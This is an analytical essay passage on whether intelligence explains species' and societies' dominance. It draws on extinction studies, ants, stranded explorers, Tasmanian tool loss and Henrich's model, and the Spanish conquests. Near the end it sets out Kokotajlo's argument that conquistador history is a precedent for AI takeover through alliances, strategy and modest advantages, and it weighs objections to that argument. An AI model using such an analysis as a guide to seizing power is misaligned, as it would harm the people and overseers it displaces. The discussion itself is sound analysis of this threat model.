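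*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also found that species with larger brains tended to face greater risk, both overall and from hunting. It suggests that hunters may target species with more developed mental or social abilities. Range size predicted overall risk more reliably than brain size did.

On the other side, Simon Ducatez and colleagues measured inventiveness more directly in 2020 by collecting more than 3,800 reports of wild birds getting food in new ways. Species with more such inventions were less likely to be at risk of extinction, mainly because they coped better with changes to their habitat. Dembitzer and colleagues, who compared the brains of living and extinct mammals, also cite research linking large brains to a lower risk of extinction in living birds and mammals.

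These findings can all be correct, because a large brain may reduce both deaths and births. *Slowly but Surely* found that young primates survive better in species with larger brains, but that those species start breeding later. The danger determines which effect matters more, as an invented example shows.

| Starting from 100 adults | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
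| Adults alive after a year | 70 | 92 |
| Young added | 40 | 11 |
| Total in an ordinary year | 110 | 103 |
| Total if hunters also kill 5 per cent of each species | about 104 | about 98 |
| Total if drought kills 20 per cent of the small-brained species but the other finds new food | 88 | 103 |

The large-brained species survives the drought because of its intelligence, but it declines when hunted, because its intelligence does not protect it from guns and it breeds too slowly to replace the animals killed.

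The results can also depend on which species researchers compare. One of the main ways large brains increase extinction risk is by slowing reproduction. Comparing only species that breed at the same speed excludes this effect, while comparing all species of the same body size includes it. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues separated this indirect effect from any direct effect of brain size, and found no direct effect in either direction. The studies also differ in what they measured, since Ducatez studied inventiveness in birds, whereas Abelson and Gonzalez-Voyer studied brain size in mammals.

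Most of these studies compare how well animals survive threats that people create. Coping well with the loss of its forest does not give a species any control over whether people clear the forest.

### Ants

Ants are very successful without much individual intelligence. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of dry carbon, a standard measure for comparing living mass. The other figures in the table come from a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo.

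| Group | Approximate mass (million tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| Bacteria | 70,000 |
| Livestock | 100 |
| Humans | 60 |
| Ants | 12 |
| Wild mammals | 7 |
| Wild birds | 2 |

The world's ants outweigh all wild mammals and wild birds combined, but humans together weigh about five times as much as the ants. These estimates are rough, especially for ants, because researchers have to extrapolate from samples of soil and leaf litter to whole continents.

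Ants also have large effects on other species. They turn soil, spread seeds and eat huge numbers of insects. The antbirds in Martin and Ghalambor's study get much of their food by following army ants. Ants' influence depends on cooperation as well as mass, since thousands of simple individuals in a colony can do what none could do alone.

Some ants control other species in a way that resembles farming. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food, feeding it chopped leaves and removing moulds that attack it. The fungus depends on the ants, so in a narrow sense they control its fate. Natural selection built this behaviour over millions of years, without any ant working out how to farm. This suggests that one species can control another without being intelligent in the sense of predicting and steering across many kinds of situation.

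But this control is narrow. A leafcutter colony cannot switch to growing mushrooms or breeding beetles when its fungus fails. Humans have domesticated hundreds of plants and animals within about 12,000 years, often in places their ancestors had never seen. If intelligence helps a species control others, the advantage may lie in the range of species it can control and how quickly it can learn to do so.

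Arguably, a person should be compared with an ant colony rather than a single ant. A colony can find short routes to food and divide work among its members without anyone in charge, so it may be more intelligent than they are. That would make ants a weaker example of success without intelligence, but a colony still does nothing like planning for a different continent.

### Persistence as a measure of success

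A more radical way to judge intelligence is by how long the species that have it survive. Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people choose measures of success that favour their own abilities, such as technology and control of the environment. He prefers persistence because it applies to any form of life and because a species must survive to achieve anything else.

Humans do badly by this measure. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Klotz puts the age of cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, at 2.7 to 3.5 billion years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as humans, with little change in form.

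Mass extinctions provide a second line of evidence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out, including all dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, or to live in burrows or water. The mammals that survived had modest brains, which grew only later, as mammals spread into the places dinosaurs had left. Klotz concludes that intelligence did not help in the crisis itself, but he accepts that no animal alive then could have foreseen or stopped an asteroid.

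Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. In his view, an ability to change the world fundamentally will also produce dangers that those who have it can't fully predict or control.

The comparison of ages is partly unfair because *Homo sapiens* is one species, whereas cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs are large groups whose individual species have appeared and died out. The matching group for humans might be the mammals, which are over 200 million years old. Klotz acknowledges another bias, that the old lineages alive today are the ones that happened to survive. Many equally simple ones died out. He presents his argument as suggestive and claims only that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence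 is an advantage in the long run.

Even a longer record of survival would not measure a group's control over other species. A group can last for hundreds of millions of years because it lives where it has few competitors or because it can survive on very little. Cyanobacteria changed the fate of almost all other life by filling the air with oxygen, but the oxygen was a by-product of photosynthesis. They could not adjust how much they released in order to spare or kill particular microbes.

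Klotz does not dispute that humans are ecologically dominant today. His argument is about how long their dominance will last, and a species that destroys itself loses its power over others. But a species can also survive for a very long time without having power over others. Horseshoe crabs were around long before the first dinosaurs, and people now catch them for bait and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. In some places, officials limit how many crabs people may take.

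## Tasmania and stranded explorers

Comparing groups of people, rather than people with other animals, can show whether human brains or human culture matters more, because other animals lack both. European explorers stranded in Australia or the Arctic had the same kind of brain as the local people but knew much less about living there. In Tasmania, people may have lost some of their ancestors' tools without any change in their brains.

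If humans owe their power mainly to individual intelligence, capable adults should cope fairly well in an unfamiliar place by working things out. They should do much worse if human power depends on cumulative culture, because nobody can reinvent in a few months what a society has learned over thousands of years.

### Explorers who starved

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia to the Gulf of Carpentaria. On the way north, according to The Dig Tree's *bush tucker*, Aboriginal people gave them fish. Burke, Wills and a third man, John King, returned to their depot on Cooper Creek on 21 April 1861, exhausted and starving. Their supply party had gone, leaving only a few basic rations.

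The Yandruwandha people (also spelled Yantruwanta) lived well along the creek. One of their staples was nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases they made into cakes. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, Burke hated depending on people he thought inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men kept gathering nardoo and made it their main food.

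Nardoo contains a lot of thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, explains that the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it neutralised part of the enzyme, and that their varied diet supplied the vitamins they needed. The explorers copied the cakes but did not soak the nardoo first. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". He and Burke died, probably of beriberi, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who cared for him until a rescue party arrived in September.

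Intelligence gave the explorers little help with this problem. The cakes filled their stomachs, and the harm came slowly enough to look like ordinary hunger. Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins, and even the Yandruwandha, who could prepare nardoo safely, did not know why their method worked.

The men were already starving when they began to live on nardoo, so it is hard to say how much the missing step shortened their lives. King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him, not because he had learned to live there alone. His survival shows the value of belonging to a group that has the right knowledge.

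The two ships of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men eventually died, although Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 to 1905, learned from the Inuit how to dress and how to travel with dogs, and then completed the Northwest Passage. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Amundsen had to feed a crew of six, while Franklin had more than a hundred men, too many for local hunting to support easily.

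Burke's and Franklin's parties both had some inherited knowledge. They could navigate by the stars and use guns that no member could have invented. But much of what they knew suited other places, and they could not work out in time what else they needed to know to survive.

### Tools in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to the Australian mainland. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and left a strait about 200 km wide. After that, the Tasmanians apparently had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived.

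Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians lost several useful skills during this isolation. By the time Europeans described them, they had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt measured the complexity of the food-getting tools of 23 hunter-gatherer groups, partly by counting the parts of each tool. The Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and also had little contact with the mainland.

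Tasmanians may never have had some of the tools missing from their small toolkit. The clearest evidence that they lost any comes from bone tools, which they were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found 3 stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. People probably used some of them to make warm clothes. Europeans saw Tasmanians wearing only wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, with grease or ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks.

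Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Fish had earlier supplied an estimated 21 per cent of the meat people ate. When Europeans offered the Tasmanians fish, the Tasmanians refused it in disgust. One archaeologist has suggested that the old bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians might never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that never developing fishing on a cool island surrounded by fish would be just as puzzling as giving it up.

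He also doubts that the climate made complex tools unnecessary. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar or colder climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. They had bows, bird snares, fishing nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice Tasmania's population, and its people stayed in contact with their neighbours to the north.

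Other islanders may have lost skills in a similar way. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people on the remote Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose ancestors must have come in seagoing canoes, had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing. They had the materials for canoes but apparently no longer knew how to build them.

### Henrich's model

Henrich explains these losses without assuming any change in intelligence. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, but most copies are worse than the original. A few people do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the next generation learns from the best of them. A large group has more of these people, so it can make up for the skill lost in copying.

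Let *N* be the number of learners and *β* the spread of their results. The most common result of copying falls short of the model's skill by *α*. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high skill. Because of that tail, the average result is slightly better than the most common one and falls short by *α* − *εβ*, where *ε* is about 0.577.

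In a group with the same distribution of skill, the best person is expected to exceed the average by *β* ln *N*. Average skill therefore rises by *β* ln *N* when everyone learns from the best person, and falls by *α* − *εβ* because of imperfect copying. Together these give the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Skill is stable when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for *N* gives the number of learners needed to avoid a loss:

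*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

A skill is harder to maintain if copying usually loses a lot (a large *α*) or if learners make similar mistakes (a small *β*). To maintain the skill, a group needs about 620 learners when *α*/*β* is 7 and about 4,500 when it is 9. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and counts only one sex because men and women did different work, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill. The table shows how much skills of different difficulty would change, in units of *β*, if the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000.

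| *α*/*β* | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,500 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

The easiest of these skills keeps improving after the drop, but more slowly. The middle one begins to deteriorate, and people eventually replace it with something easier to learn. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. But nobody has measured *α* or *β* for a real tool, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

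According to *Scientists can’t decide if shoulders of giants were broader* in Science News, researchers have since applied the equation to the larger question of how *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the globe. Henrich suggested that modern humans may have had better technology than Neanderthals because their groups were larger or better connected, not because their brains were better.

### Who people learn from

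The assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person is unrealistic. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point to studies of small societies in which children mostly learn from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, or copy only the most common behaviour, a larger population does not produce greater skill.

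Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had already argued that it is conservative to assume every learner can copy the best person. If learners can reach only the best person nearby, the effective number of learners is smaller, which makes losses more likely. His original paper also included a version where people copy the best person with probability *p* and otherwise copy a parent. The rate of change is then *p* times the original expression, so the threshold stays the same as long as *p* is above zero.

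This result depends on the assumption that copying parents causes no loss on average. If it caused as much loss as copying an expert, the change would be −*α* + *εβ* + *pβ* ln *N*, and the threshold would rise to exp((*α*/*β* − *ε*)/*p*). With *α*/*β* at 7 and *p* at one half, a group would need about 380,000 learners instead of 620. The real loss is probably smaller, since children can watch their parents for years, but the prediction for a population the size of Tasmania's is very sensitive to the size of this loss.

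Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people in small societies often learn in two stages, first from their parents and later by copying someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. In laboratory experiments, larger and better-connected groups have accumulated more skill at new tasks, and some experiments reproduced the loss of skill in small groups.

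Evidence from real societies is less consistent. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one of them in a sample of ten groups in Oceania. In four others, only the riskiness of the environment mattered. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists who can practise a difficult craft full time, so a link between population size and complex tools need not come from having more experts to copy.

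Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the people living in each society, when they should have counted the people who exchanged knowledge, since a small band can learn from its neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can attribute any failed prediction to unrecorded contacts. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues clarify that they reject only the use of population size to explain the archaeological record, not every role for it in cultural evolution.

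### What Tasmanians kept

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) argues that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their work. He thinks people are more likely to give up a skill because they have changed how they get food or adopted another technology than because they lack experts to copy. Learning a skill takes time, and it is sensible to abandon the skill if the tool is no longer worth that time.

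Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego is evidence against Read's explanation as a full account, since people in a similar environment found many more tools worth making. Read's explanation could still hold for particular tools. A group with plenty of seals and shellfish, for instance, might reasonably have stopped fishing.

Read also doubted that bands in different parts of Tasmania learned much from one another. Henrich pointed out that hunting with dogs, which Europeans introduced, spread quickly across the island, and that people used stone from a quarry 80 km away. His model depends on contact between bands, because if they had always learned only from their own members, losing the connection to the mainland would have made no difference to them.

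Vaesen and colleagues raise a more damaging problem. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which took more skill. They also kept a large body of songs, dances and stories. If isolation destroyed the hardest skills first, bone points should have outlasted many of these.

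Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanian canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women sometimes towed by swimming alongside. Some bone tools may have been harder to use well than to make, especially for sewing. Henrich and colleagues left their answer on Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that the theory did not depend on this one case.

The evidence for a general collapse of technology in Tasmania is weak. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and probably stopped fishing, but many of the other tools they supposedly lost may never have reached the island. People with the same mental abilities had very different toolkits on the two sides of the strait, whether because of isolation, changing needs or inventions made after the sea rose.

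### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In Henrich's model, tools can improve without anyone understanding them, as long as people can tell which ones work best. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, using a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants could slide four weights along the wheel's spokes to make it go faster. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel turns more easily when the weights are close to the axis, and it accelerates faster at the start when its centre of mass is higher.

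The participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person. To measure understanding, Derex and colleagues showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs covered the effect of moving the weights in or out, and five covered the centre of mass. The wheels became faster over the generations, but the participants' understanding did not improve.

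In other chains, people could also pass on their theories of how the wheel worked, but this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most people formed a simple theory about one of the two factors, and those who inherited such a theory tried fewer arrangements. A mistaken or partial explanation can therefore make it harder for the next person to learn.

The anthropologist Olivier Morin praised the experiment but questioned how much it proved. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he notes that the participants avoided changes that would have reduced both speed and acceleration, so they had some understanding, though imperfect, and were not experimenting at random. The wheel was also unusually easy to improve by trial and error because every attempt produced an exact speed within seconds, whereas someone preparing nardoo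 has to wait weeks for the result.

Later work has found a larger role for understanding. In a partial replication published in 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues found that participants' understanding increased as the wheel improved. The same year, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanical principles behind their bows but not others. People who make real tools may spend decades with them, far longer than a student spends with a wheel in a laboratory.

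### Reasoning or social learning

The wheel experiment was part of a wider dispute about why humans are so successful. In his 2010 paper "The cognitive niche", the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans live by figuring out how things work and using that knowledge to get past the defences of plants and animals. Plants take many generations to evolve a poison, and antelopes take many to evolve greater speed, but within a lifetime people can invent a way to remove the poison or trap the antelope. He argues that language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability because they let people share what they discover.

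Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in "The cultural niche" (2011) that people may be more intelligent than other animals, but no individual is nearly intelligent enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. Humans succeed because they learn from one another so well that small improvements accumulate, often without anyone knowing why they work.

| | Reasoning (Pinker) | Social learning (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) |
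|---|---|---|
| Main source of new tools | People understand a problem and invent a solution | People copy successful methods and keep improvements, including lucky ones |
| Why people copy others | To share what someone has worked out | To get knowledge that no one person could work out |
| What an intelligent newcomer can do alone | Solve many local problems | Solve only a few of them |
| Evidence that is hard to explain | Explorers who starved among well-fed people | Inventions that people designed from an understanding of causes |

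The two accounts overlap a good deal. Pinker treats language and the sharing of know-how as central. Boyd says in *Can technology improve even though people* (2019), an Arizona State University release about the wheel experiment, that intelligence is "of course" important for human adaptation, but not enough. They disagree mainly about how much of each improvement comes from understanding and how much from copying whatever works.

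The cases of stranded explorers support the social account for problems with slow or hidden effects, where people have little evidence to reason from. The reasoning account works better for problems whose causes people can see. A hunter who knows that antelopes come to a waterhole at dusk can plan an ambush there without copying anyone. Most technology probably needs both reasoning and social learning, since a person can reason about a bow only after someone has passed on the idea of one.

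The definition of intelligence makes the dispute harder to settle. If intelligence is the ability to predict and steer, the Yandruwandha were more intelligent than Burke about food, because they could predict which cakes were safe and he could not, though nobody would expect them to have done better on a reasoning test. On this definition, groups can differ greatly in intelligence even if their members are born with the same abilities.

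Such differences can also decide who dominates whom. While King was alone at Cooper Creek, his life depended on the Yandruwandha. But he came from a society with ships, guns and millions of people, and settlers from that society later took the Yandruwandha's land. In Tasmania, people had lived without outside help for about 10,000 years when British settlement began in 1803. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had reduced a population of several thousand to a few hundred, and the colonial government had moved most of the survivors to a small island in the strait.

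## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Between 1519 and 1533, a few hundred Spaniards helped overthrow two empires of millions in Mexico and Peru. The British settlers who took land in Tasmania and at Cooper Creek, by contrast, came from a society far larger than the ones they displaced. There is no evidence that the Spaniards were more intelligent or physically stronger than the people they fought.

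Spain and the Mexica, the rulers of the Aztec empire, also had much in common. Both had cities, markets, writing and social ranks, and both had built empires out of many small states. The archaeologist David Carballo found these parallels, and the historian Jason Dyck describes them in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan

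Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, took his figures from Wikipedia. Cortés's goal was Tenochtitlan, the Mexica's island capital of over 200,000 people. On the way he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him.

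This arrangement collapsed in 1520. The expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left about 200 men in the capital, marched to the coast, defeated the force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left behind massacred Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was trapped in the palace with his men. Moctezuma died, though the sources disagree about who killed him, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

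They took refuge in Tlaxcala, whose leaders could probably have destroyed them but chose to renew the alliance. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Over the following months, Cortés and the Tlaxcalans won over or defeated the towns around the lake. Porters carried the timbers of 13 boats over the mountains to the lake. The siege began in May 1521. The attackers cut off fresh water and food, and the last emperor surrendered in August.

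### The capture of Atahualpa

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca on 15 November 1532 with 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar and was camped nearby with his army. Times Higher Education's *No Incas in Hastings* puts its size at about 40,000, and PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* at 80,000.

Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting and hid his men in the buildings around the town square. The next day Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. A friar told him to accept Christianity and handed him a religious book, and Atahualpa threw it to the ground. The Spaniards then fired their cannon into the crowd and charged on horseback. The square had few exits, so many people died in the crush. Pizarro's men seized Atahualpa, and the army outside the town did not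 attack.

The PBS television account gives 7,000 Inca dead and no Spanish dead, which would mean about 42 Inca killed for every Spaniard present. Pizarro's secretary put the dead in the square at 2,000. Historians have little to check such figures against. The archaeologist Alan Covey points out, in one of the books Dyck reviews, that few people recorded the last days of Inca rule, and Spaniards who had taken no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts.

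Atahualpa had his subjects fill a room with gold as ransom, but Pizarro executed him after eight months of captivity, as Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) recounts. While he was a prisoner, his generals obeyed his orders and did not risk his life by attacking. Pizarro then allied with Incas who had opposed Atahualpa and with peoples who resented Inca rule, entered the capital, Cuzco, and installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor.

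Manco rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and the Spaniards did not defeat the last Inca state until 1572.

| Event | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in Mexico, 1519 | about 500 | none at first | an empire of several million people |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 warriors |
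| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | few | 40,000–80,000 soldiers |

Spaniards therefore made up 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. The troop estimates for the siege are so rough that either side may have been larger.

### Horses, steel and geography

The best-known explanation of these conquests comes from Jared Diamond's book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In the lecture *Jared Diamond Talk*, he asks why the Aztecs or Incas did not conquer Europe instead. His immediate answer is that Europeans had steel swords, guns and horses, while their opponents had weapons of stone and wood.

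*Farmer Power*, a chapter of the book, explains why one side had these advantages by tracing them back to farming. Eurasia had many wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and its long east–west axis helped crops and livestock to spread. Farming produced surplus food, which supported dense populations and full-time soldiers, metalworkers, officials and scribes. Domesticated horses could be used in war. Livestock also passed on germs that evolved into human diseases such as smallpox and measles, to which Eurasians gradually acquired some resistance. This explanation does not require Europeans to have been more intelligent than anyone else.

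Cajamarca is the best evidence for the military part of Diamond's account. Pizarro had almost no local allies there, and his 168 men could hardly have won on foot with wooden clubs. Horses were especially useful on open ground against people who had never faced cavalry.

Weapons explain less of the conquest of Mexico. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo told an audience later in 2020 that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Horses were also of limited use in a city of canals. The Spaniards also soon lost their monopoly on new weapons. Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

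Steel and horses helped small groups of Spaniards survive battles that would otherwise have killed them. This mattered a great deal because it meant they could look for allies.

### Smallpox

In Peru, disease helped cause the division that Pizarro exploited. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought over the succession. In Mexico, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala. It killed Tlaxcalans as well as Mexica but relatively few Spaniards, many of whom had survived it as children. When one of Tlaxcala's main rulers died of it, Cortés took part in confirming his successor.

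How much disease explains depends on what an epidemic does to a state. If 500 invaders face an empire of 5 million, there are 10,000 people for every invader. If disease kills half the population, the ratio is still 5,000 to one, and even after a 90 per cent loss it is 1,000 to one. If power falls only in proportion to population, disease cannot account for the conquests. But an epidemic may weaken a state out of proportion to the death toll, as it clearly did in Peru, by killing commanders, leaving fields untended or setting off disputes over who should rule.

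Disease probably mattered more after the conquests than during them. The indigenous population of Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent over the following century, in repeated epidemics, while Spaniards kept arriving. If the native majority had recovered its numbers, it would have been much harder to rule.

### Allies with their own aims

The historian Matthew Restall objects to accounts that put a handful of Europeans at the centre. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that the conquistadors were neither a royal army nor a band of exceptional men. Black Africans and many more indigenous people fought alongside them. Publishers Weekly summarises the book as arguing that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

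Restall named contagious disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel as the factors that doomed the Aztecs, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet. But SuperSummary, a study guide, reports that he regards the claim that weapons explain everything as a new form of the old belief in European superiority. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a reviewer replied that earlier historians had already debunked most of these myths and that few of Restall's readers still believed them.

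Later work has taken Restall's argument further. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans and Totonacs joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to their own political goals, and life improved for some peoples for a while after the Mexica fell. In his 2021 afterword, Restall criticised his own phrase "native allies" because local leaders often arranged the alliances themselves.

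The evidence for Tenochtitlan favours Restall and Rinke. The army that took the city was about 99 per cent indigenous, and the Spaniards would not have survived to besiege it without Tlaxcala. Diamond's account is stronger on Cajamarca and on why the ships crossed the Atlantic in only one direction. To some extent the two sides answer different questions, since a theory about the advantages of continents cannot explain why the Tlaxcalans chose to fight beside Cortés in 1521.

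Cortés did not yet dominate the Tlaxcalans when Tenochtitlan fell, and he needed them more than they needed him. The Spaniards later dominated them by breaking treaties with their allies, bringing in more settlers and ruling through local nobles who already knew how to collect tribute. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status, but Spain decided which privileges came with it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors to argue that an AI might take power without overwhelming technology. His historical claim is that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even with only modest advantages, little knowledge of the place and serious divisions among its members.

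Kokotajlo's third example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and control its trade. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon. Kokotajlo stresses that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. Smallpox therefore cannot fully explain why small Iberian forces kept winning. The Portuguese did, however, have better ships and some local allies.

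Kokotajlo doubts that technology was enough either. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he thinks they probably would not have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than the Spaniards did. He suggests that the invaders also needed their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had acquired through practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. Atahualpa had no comparable experience of foreigners who might kidnap him.

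In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as mainly a process of persuading people to obey. An invader wins a small battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next one. For example, if each victory doubled the size of an army, 500 men would become 64,000 after seven victories. A small initial advantage could then matter greatly if it was enough to win the first few battles and enemies kept changing sides.

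One of the three main objections is that Kokotajlo chose successes. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that there were few failures. When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. But some expeditions lost to the people they attacked. Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition to Yucatán in 1517 and killed about half its men, and later invaders needed some twenty years to gain control of the north of the peninsula. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have survived. These failures make it much harder to say how likely such a conquest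 is, though they do not refute the claim that one is possible.

Another objection is that Tenochtitlan is a poor example of a small force defeating a large one if about 99 per cent of the besieging army was indigenous. Kokotajlo largely accepts this in his later model, which makes alliances the main mechanism. The model still has to explain why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge.

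The third objection, that the conquistadors had an empire behind them, is part of the answer. Kokotajlo calls the conquests examples of private groups defeating states, because Spain never fought with close to its full strength. He also grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences by claiming to speak for a great king. Ships from Spain's Caribbean colonies brought Cortés men, horses and gunpowder after his retreat from Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Manco destroyed four columns and still faced new arrivals, but he had no overseas population from which to draw reinforcements.

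Kokotajlo first responded to critics, including Matthew Barnett, by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that limit after reading three long histories. The limit seems worth keeping for Peru, where Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war.

### The Mapuche

The Spaniards failed to conquer the Mapuche of southern Chile, even though they had steel, horses, guns and indigenous auxiliaries, and European diseases killed many Mapuche. The Mapuche had earlier stopped the Incas as well.

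Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south. One of his Mapuche servants, Lautaro, worked with his horses, learned how the Spaniards fought, and escaped. In December 1553 Lautaro's forces attacked Valdivia at Tucapel in successive waves, so that fresh warriors kept facing tired horses and riders. They killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. After they killed another governor in 1598, the Spaniards abandoned all their towns south of the Biobío River except for coastal outposts, and in 1641 they recognised the river as a border.

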